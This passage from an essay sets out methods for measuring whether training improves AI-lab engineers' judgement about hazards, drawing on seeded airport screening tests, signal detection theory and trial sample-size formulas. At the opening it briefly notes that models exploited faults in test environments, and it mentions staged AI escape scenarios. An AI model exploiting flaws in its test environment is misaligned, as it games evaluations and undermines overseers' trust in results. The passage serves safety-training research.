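Anthropic's searches could also provide material for harmless versions of a scenario. The company found faults in its test environments that models had exploited, but none had led to a compromise of outside systems. A team could practise telling such a fault from a real escape, then decide whether to repair the environment before the next test or stop everything immediately.

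Before each session, the scenario's author should check that the tools, permissions and contacts still exist. Engineers who have recently run similar tests can then replace details that no longer make sense. Near misses from the past three months are a good source of new scenarios, as long as the scenarios don't blame the people involved.

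## How to measure whether judgement has improved

If a lab repeats the clinic exercise every three months and scores rise, staff may be judging hazards better, or they may just have learned how the exercises go. To tell which, the lab needs a measure that doesn't depend on the course, and several are available.

| Measure | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction survey | Whether people liked the course or expect to use it | People can enjoy a course that changes nothing |
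| Quiz | Whether they know the rules and the common hazards | Knowing a rule is different from remembering it at work |
| Situational judgement test | Whether they can choose a sensible response to a written situation | The question points out the hazard |
| Scored simulation | Whether they notice, decide and act in a realistic task | They know it is an exercise |
| Seeded test | Whether they notice and respond to a harmless hazard that somebody has planted in their normal work | It takes effort to prepare, and staff may resent it |
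| Work records | How they plan tests and raise concerns | Tidy paperwork can hide poor judgement |
| Real incidents | Whether harm has fallen | There are too few to count |

The measures near the bottom are closer to what an employer cares about, but they take longer and cost more. Most employers have used only those near the top. In an American industry survey from the mid-1990s, companies measured participants' reactions to over 90% of their courses, learning in about a third, and behaviour at work in about 10%.

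### What satisfaction and quiz scores predict

The early measures would be enough if they predicted behaviour. To test this, Alliger, Tannenbaum and colleagues (1998) collected 111 correlations from 34 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Relations Among Training Criteria*. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that one score doesn't help predict the other. In the last column below, I convert the correlation into the chance that someone in the top half on the early measure is also in the top half for using the training at work, assuming both sets of scores follow bell curves.

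| Early measure | Correlation with use at work | Number of correlations | Chance of being in the top half at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking the course | 0.07 | 6 | 52% |
| Judging it useful | 0.18 | 3 | 56% |
| Knowledge straight afterwards | 0.11 | 16 | 54% |
| Knowledge some time later | 0.08 | 4 | 53% |
| Demonstrating the skill in training | 0.18 | 7 | 56% |

People's answers about whether a course would be useful predicted their behaviour at least as well as tests of what they knew, but this result rests on only three correlations, so I wouldn't rely on the ranking. Alliger and colleagues suggest that people asked about usefulness also think about the job they are going back to. For example, an engineer may know how to pause a run but also know that their manager won't allow it.

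The correlations were higher when both measures closely matched what the course had taught (0.16) than when one of them did not (0.04). A lab that teaches people to check who receives a model's output should therefore measure whether they do this on the job, rather than rate how careful they are in general.

These figures describe differences between individuals, not whether the course helped the group. If a course improved everyone's knowledge equally and everyone's conduct equally, it would have worked, but the correlation between knowledge and conduct could still be zero.

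Average effects across studies don't show that a quiz can replace a measure of behaviour. In *Effectiveness of training in organizations*, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues found almost identical average effects for reactions (*d* = 0.60), learning (0.63), behaviour (0.62) and results (0.62). But these averages come from different sets of studies, and researchers who measure behaviour may be studying better courses. Grossman (2011) reports that the effects fell substantially when researchers compared learning with later behaviour at work.

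### Situational judgement tests

In a situational judgement test, people read about a problem at work and choose or rank possible responses. An item based on the clinic exercise might include the odd booking and the colleague's assurance that the test is offline, followed by four options: cancel the run, pause it and ask for the traffic log, mention the booking in the summary, or wait for the results.

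The evidence on these tests comes from selecting people, which is what employers and medical schools mostly use them for. *Situational judgement test validity for selection* (2020) pooled 26 studies of medical selection and found an average correlation of 0.32 between test scores and later performance in dealing with people at work. By the same conversion as above, someone in the top half on the test has about a 60% chance of being in the top half at work. Results varied widely between studies, and some of the higher ones had been adjusted upwards for imprecise measurement. *The validity of single-response situational judgment tests*, a meta-analysis of a simpler kind of test in which people rate one response to each situation, found a correlation of only 0.18 before correction.

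These tests are probably better than a knowledge quiz, but not by enough to replace measures of actual behaviour. Predicting who will be a considerate doctor is also a different task from detecting what a half-day course changed.

Someone has to decide which answers are right. *The Development of a Hybrid Scoring Key for a Situational Judgment Test* (Findlay, 2007) is a thesis on this problem for a test meant to evaluate training. If the trainers write the scoring key, people can score well by repeating the trainers' opinions. If outside experts write it, they may disagree, as Anthropic and the Philadelphia police did about how fast a warning should arrive. I would drop any item on which the experts disagree, or give credit for both answers.

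People can also now cheat on a judgement test by asking a chatbot for the answers. Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, in *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*, gave an established test to five chatbots and 276 people, and three of the chatbots did significantly better than the people. Virginia Tech's *The days of unproctored testing may be over* (2025) concludes that few if any unsupervised tests are safe from this kind of cheating. Staff at an AI company have better models than those and know how to use them, so a test they take alone at their desks reveals very little about their own judgement.

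Even under supervision, the item about the clinic reveals the problem, so it can't test whether people would notice it themselves. A scored simulation can put the booking in line 212 of a log and record who finds it. The lab would need two scenarios of its own. Half the teams would do the first before training and the second afterwards, and the other half would do them in reverse order. Otherwise, if the second scenario were easier, the higher scores would look like learning.

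### Planted weapons at airport checkpoints

Airports have run seeded tests on a huge scale for years. The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales's *One year later* traces it to the psychologist Donald Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar operators and factory inspectors.

In the airport version, threat image projection, a security officer looks at X-ray images of passengers' bags, and software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into 1% to 4% of them. An officer who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was artificial. If it was, the officer looks at the bag again without it; otherwise, colleagues search the bag. The system records which inserted items the officer caught and which the officer missed.

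The planted images also keep officers alert. Real bombs are so rare that an officer may never see one, and people are worse at finding things they hardly ever encounter.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million planted images that 728 officers at one European airport saw over four years. They wanted to know how many images it takes to measure one person. The answer depends on reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people and not from luck. It grows with the number of tests according to the Spearman–Brown formula:

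reliability of *k* tests = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *r* is the reliability of a single test. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual, which took between 159 and 324 images, depending on the half-year.

An AI lab can't come close to this. If 100 tests give a reliability of 0.7, then *r* is about 0.023. An engineer who meets one seeded test every three months would have a yearly score with a reliability of 0.09, so more than nine-tenths of the differences between engineers would be luck. AI hazards may separate people better than baggage images do, but they would have to do so many times better to make up for so few tests. A lab can't use seeded tests to decide which engineers are careless, but it can still use them to compare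 large groups, because luck averages out.

Buser and colleagues also checked whether officers who caught more planted images caught more real objects. The airport had sent people through security with hidden weapons 1,184 times, and officers found 79% of the weapons. Officers whose hit rate on planted images was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding a real weapon, which would correspond to a detection rate of roughly 85% rather than 79%. This result is useful because earlier evidence was mixed, with a correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another, but it comes from one airport.

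The planted images were easier to detect than the real objects, so an officer who catches 90% of the planted images will probably catch a smaller share of the real objects. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had officers rate a sample of planted images, and 34% contained visible flaws or showed an unrealistic situation. An engineer would likewise soon recognise a planted log entry with slightly odd formatting.

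Seeded tests can also reveal bad working conditions. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which officers with a high workload started missing more planted items after ten minutes. Shorter shifts at the screen seem a better remedy for that than more training.

The biggest gap in the airport data is that nobody could calculate false alarms, which matters because an officer who rejected every bag would have had a perfect hit rate. The system counted how many ordinary bags officers rejected, but many of those contained an oversized bottle or a laptop that should have been in a separate tray, so rejecting them was correct.

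### More escalation is not better judgement

Suppose a lab plants hazards and harmless oddities in its engineers' work. Before a course, engineers escalate 60% of the hazards and 10% of the harmless cases. Afterwards, they escalate 80% and 30%. They now catch a third more hazards, but they also escalate three times as many harmless cases.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, separates two things that this figure combines. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes them as sensitivity, the ability to tell the two kinds of case apart, and response bias, the general readiness to say yes. The theory assumes that every case arouses some suspicion in the engineer, who escalates when it passes a threshold. Hazards arouse more suspicion on average, but some harmless cases arouse more than some hazards do. An engineer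 who lowers the threshold therefore escalates more hazards but also more harmless cases.

The usual measure of sensitivity is *d′*, pronounced "d-prime", which is not the effect size *d*:

*d′* = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, about 0.84 for 80% and about −1.28 for 10%. A *d′* of 0 means people can't tell hazards from harmless cases at all, and higher values mean they do so better.

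- **Before the course:** z(60%) − z(10%) = 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.53
- **After the course:** z(80%) − z(30%) = 0.84 + 0.52, or about 1.37

Staff have become more willing to report, but no better at telling hazards from harmless cases. I wouldn't say they have become worse, because a fall this small could easily be chance, even with 250 hazards and 250 harmless cases in each round. With an 80% hit rate, the false alarm rate would have had to be below about 24% to count as an improvement.

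Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the share of hazards caught can make a change of threshold look like better discernment. If engineers with a *d′* of 1.53 lower their threshold until they catch 80% of hazards, their false-alarm rate rises to 24%. The gap between the two rates widens from 50 points to 56, although their ability hasn't changed. Higham, a psychologist at Southampton, and colleagues warn that differences in average ratings can mislead in a similar way.

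(*d′* has its own assumptions, mainly that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of case. Asking people to rate their suspicion on a scale lets researchers check this and use measures that assume less.)

In *He's guilty!*, Meissner and Kassin (2002) had 49 police investigators judge whether suspects on video were lying. Training and experience made investigators more likely to say that a suspect was lying, but no more accurate.

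Researchers disagree about whether games that teach people to spot fake news make players better at telling it from true news or only more suspicious of all news. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five studies of two such games and found that players had become more suspicious of all news. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, then analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found better discrimination with no general rise in suspicion. The second analysis is much larger and includes videos as well as games, so I would give it more weight, but I don't think it settles the matter for every game. Both analyses needed ratings of true news as well as fake news to distinguish better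 discrimination from general suspicion.

A lower threshold isn't necessarily a mistake. If 20 of 1,000 planned tests a year are hazardous, the engineers in the example above used to catch 12 hazards and raise 98 false alarms, and now they catch 16 and raise 294. That is 49 more unnecessary checks for each additional hazard caught. At ten minutes a check, they take about eight hours, which is worthwhile if the hazard is a model contacting the police. At half a day a check, the extra work is probably too much.

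Deciding how readily engineers should report concerns means weighing missed problems against false alarms. A manager could make that decision in a one-line email ("if in doubt, ask") without buying a course. Radiologists faced a similar trade-off when they discovered that they sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, partly because their thresholds differed. They were told to go through all the images with a low threshold, then re-examine the suspicious ones with a high one. A lab could similarly ask engineers to report freely and have one experienced person sort the reports.

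### Why real incidents are too rare

An executive may reasonably object that the company should just count incidents instead. Suppose it has four a year and training halves them. How long would the company have to count before it could detect the drop?

Hayes and Bennett published a standard formula for comparing two rates in 1999. *Effect of household water treatment with chlorine on diarrhea among children*, a report on a trial in Ethiopia, uses it to work out the total observation time that each group needs. With the usual settings it is:

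years of observation per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (λ₀ + λ₁) ÷ (λ₀ − λ₁)²

- **λ₀** is the yearly number of incidents without training, here 4.
- **λ₁** is the yearly number with training, here 2.
- **1.96** sets the significance level at 5%, so a useless course would produce a "significant" difference in only one trial in twenty.
- **0.84** sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting the effect if it is real.

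The formula includes the sum of the two rates because counts of rare events fluctuate more when the average is higher. It divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so halving the effect roughly quadruples the time needed. Here the sum is 6 and the squared difference is 4, which gives 7.84 × 6 ÷ 4, or about 12 years for the trained group and another 12 for the untrained one. By then the company will have replaced its models, tools and most of its staff.

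Chance alone is enough to make it slow to tell from incident counts whether judgement has improved. A company that averages four incidents a year will have two or fewer in about one year out of four, even without training.

The trial could instead watch 12 companies for one year, which also provides 12 years of observation, but differences between companies add noise. LibreTexts' *Interventions allocated to groups* gives a version of the formula that accounts for these differences. If companies' true rates vary by a quarter of the average, the trial needs 16 trained and 16 untrained companies, each watched for a year. There may not be 32 AI developers that do comparable work and keep honest records.

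Recorded incidents can also rise because training works. The false tip in Philadelphia was counted as an incident only when somebody found it in the transcripts. If a course had taught reviewers to look sooner and more widely, the company's count for July would have been higher.

### How many people a trial of seeded tests needs

Seeded tests solve the problem of rarity because the lab decides how many there are. Suppose that untrained staff respond correctly to 40% of planted hazards and that the lab would consider 55% a worthwhile improvement. If each person gets one hazard, the formula is:

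people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

Here *p*₀ is the untrained share, 0.40, and *p*₁ is the trained share, 0.55. Each *p*(1 − *p*) measures how much a yes-or-no result varies from person to person. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2475) ÷ 0.0225, or about 170 people per group.

That would be enough if chance assigned individuals. With whole teams it isn't, because people in one team share a manager, habits and gossip, so ten colleagues provide less information than ten strangers. *Statistical Considerations for the Design and Analysis of Pragmatic Trials* gives the correction, known as the design effect:

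design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

The number of people in a team is *m*, and the intra-team correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variation that lies between teams. With teams of ten and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, so each group needs 247 people instead of 170, or 25 teams.

Nobody has published a ρ for AI safety decisions, so 0.05 is a fairly cautious guess. *The effectiveness of a Supported Self-management task-shifting intervention for adult depression*, the plan for a trial in Vietnam, gives typical values of 0.01 to 0.05. *Working conditions of healthcare workers and clients’ satisfaction with care* uses an estimate of 0.037 from a study of Italian public servants, which would reduce the required sample to 227 per group. Safety habits may depend on a manager more than those outcomes do, so ρ could be higher. At 0.15, the trial would need about 400 per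 group.

The trial has to measure false alarms too. If they stay at 10% while correct responses rise from 40% to 55%, *d′* goes up from 1.03 to 1.41. If false alarms instead rise to 18%, *d′* barely changes, and the whole gain in correct responses comes from a lower threshold for raising an alarm. Detecting that rise in false alarms takes about 290 harmless cases per group before correcting for teams, so each person should get several. Harmless cases are easier to write than hazards, and a set made up mostly of them is closer to real work.

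### A trial with two start dates

A large developer with 50 teams could test the training by giving it to every team eventually and randomly choosing which teams go first. Including every team makes it easier to persuade managers to accept the plan. The Scottish trial of obstetric drills used a more elaborate version of this design.

| Month | 25 early teams | 25 late teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Written reminder about hazards, then the exercise | The same written reminder |
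| 4 to 6 | Planted cases | Planted cases |
| 7 | Normal work | The exercise |
| 10 to 12 | New planted cases | New planted cases |

The main comparison is in months 4 to 6, when only the early teams have done the exercise. Both groups got a reminder that the hazard exists, because the phishing trials did not show whether people learn from a lesson or only need reminding. If the early teams do better in those months, the exercise helped more than the reminder alone.

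The test comes at least two months after the exercise because a test within a week would mostly measure short-term alertness. In months 10 to 12, the lab can see whether the late teams have caught up and whether the early teams have slipped back.

In each testing period, each person gets one planted hazard and three harmless oddities at unannounced times. One hazard could be a colleague's draft instructions that let a model send messages to strangers. A matching harmless case would use the same wording, but a setting elsewhere in the file would send every message to a dummy inbox. The engineer has to check the setting to tell them apart. Different members of a team should get different cases because colleagues talk to each other.

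Airport security officers learn the result immediately, so the planted images train them as well as test them. This helps security, but it would be a problem in a trial because the late teams would be learning too. People who escalate a planted case should hear quickly that it was a test, so they don't waste time on it, but people who miss one should hear at the end of the testing period.

Two scorers judge each response against an agreed key. They see what the person wrote and did, but not names, dates or teams, because a scorer who helped design the exercise may be generous to people who took it. Simpler measures, such as how long an engineer took to report, can come from automatic records.

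Before month 1, the lab preregisters the trial by publishing a dated plan that names the main outcome, defines a correct response, sets the number of teams and describes the analysis. Without this plan, a lab that measures a dozen outcomes can nearly always find one that improved. The plan should also commit the lab to counting everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, including people who skipped the exercise. Dropping them would repeat the problem with the phishing lessons, where the employees who finished may have been more careful to begin with.

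A second outcome could be the quality of the teams' real test plans. Independent reviewers would read a random sample without knowing which teams had received the training, and check a few specific things, such as whether the team listed who could receive the model's output. This involves no deception, and it would identify teams that had become good at spotting planted cases but still wrote careless plans.

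### Labs that are too small

Few developers have 50 teams that set up risky tests. A lab with 60 relevant staff, split into two groups of 30, could reliably detect only a very large improvement, from 40% correct to about 74%, even before correcting for the grouping of staff into teams. A smaller gain would probably look like no effect, and the lab might cancel a good course.

The obvious solution is for labs to pool their teams, since ten labs with five teams each would match the number in the trial above. Teams should be randomly assigned within each lab, so that a lab with unusually strict rules contributes to both groups. The labs would need a common definition of a correct response, and I suspect that agreeing on it would take longer than running the trial. They would also need cases adapted to each lab's tools. An outside body could keep the answer key and collect only the counts. Companies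 don't like showing competitors how often their staff miss hazards, but they might accept a published result that covers all ten labs.

Large deployers are better placed than AI labs to measure whether judgement has improved. A hospital group or a bank may have thousands of people using the same AI tool, and planting an error in a practice copy of a document is much easier than staging a plausible escape by an AI model.

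A small lab on its own should probably use the exercises to find faults rather than try to prove that its course works. For example, one test can show whether anybody answers the reporting channel at nine in the evening.

### Staff who know that some hazards are fake

Covert testing can badly damage trust in a workplace if staff first learn of it by failing a test. Airport officers know that the system monitors them, and planted tests still distinguish better officers from worse ones. A lab can likewise tell staff that it plants test cases, roughly how often it does so and what happens to the results, and keep only the timing and content secret.

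I would also promise that managers never see individual results, to protect trust. The lab loses nothing by this, since a score with a reliability of 0.09 is useless for judging an engineer. Some airports reward or penalise officers for their scores, but an officer there may see hundreds of planted images in six months, which makes the score more reliable.

Neither a planted hazard nor a participant's response to it must reach outsiders. For example, an engineer who believes that a model has contacted a clinic might reasonably call the clinic. One person outside the trial should therefore hold a list of every planted case, be reachable at any hour, and remove any case that nobody has noticed before it can affect a real decision.

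Another danger is that people dismiss a real hazard as a test. Everyone has to treat every case as real until the list-holder says otherwise, and planted cases have to be rare enough to make that rule believable. Buser and colleagues describe the reverse danger at airports, where an officer may relax once the system reports that a bag contains no planted image. They recommend also continuing to send people through with real objects.

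I would use role-play to measure whether engineers persist when a manager dismisses a safety concern, because everybody in a role-play has agreed to take part. A lab could also have a manager pretend to dismiss a concern without telling the engineer. I would not do this, because an engineer who has risked a working relationship over a fake hazard may not take that risk again for a real one.

### When the score becomes the target

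Any of these measures can become unreliable once someone's bonus depends on it. If the company rewards escalations, staff will escalate trivial issues. If it rewards a low incident count, they will be slower to call something an incident. If it rewards catching planted cases, they will learn to recognise planted cases, which isn't quite the same skill as recognising real ones.

At the European airport, officers' average hit rate rose over the four years until it passed 90%. They may have become better at finding weapons, or they may have seen the same pictures too often, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell which. With nearly everyone near the top, the scores also stopped distinguishing between officers, and the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. The airport was already replacing at least 10% of the images every year, but Buser and colleagues advise replacing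 more, starting with the easiest, when the average approaches 90%.

*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large library of items that resemble real threats. An AI lab can have a language model write hundreds of variations. Engineers may also use a language model to read their logs and find these items, and I don't think the lab should forbid this. If engineers normally use such a tool, the test should measure how well they do with it, including whether they check for items it missed.

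A lab could also keep one kind of planted case out of all exercises and dashboards. If the published score rises for a year but the score on the hidden cases doesn't change, staff have learned how to do well on the test without improving their judgement.
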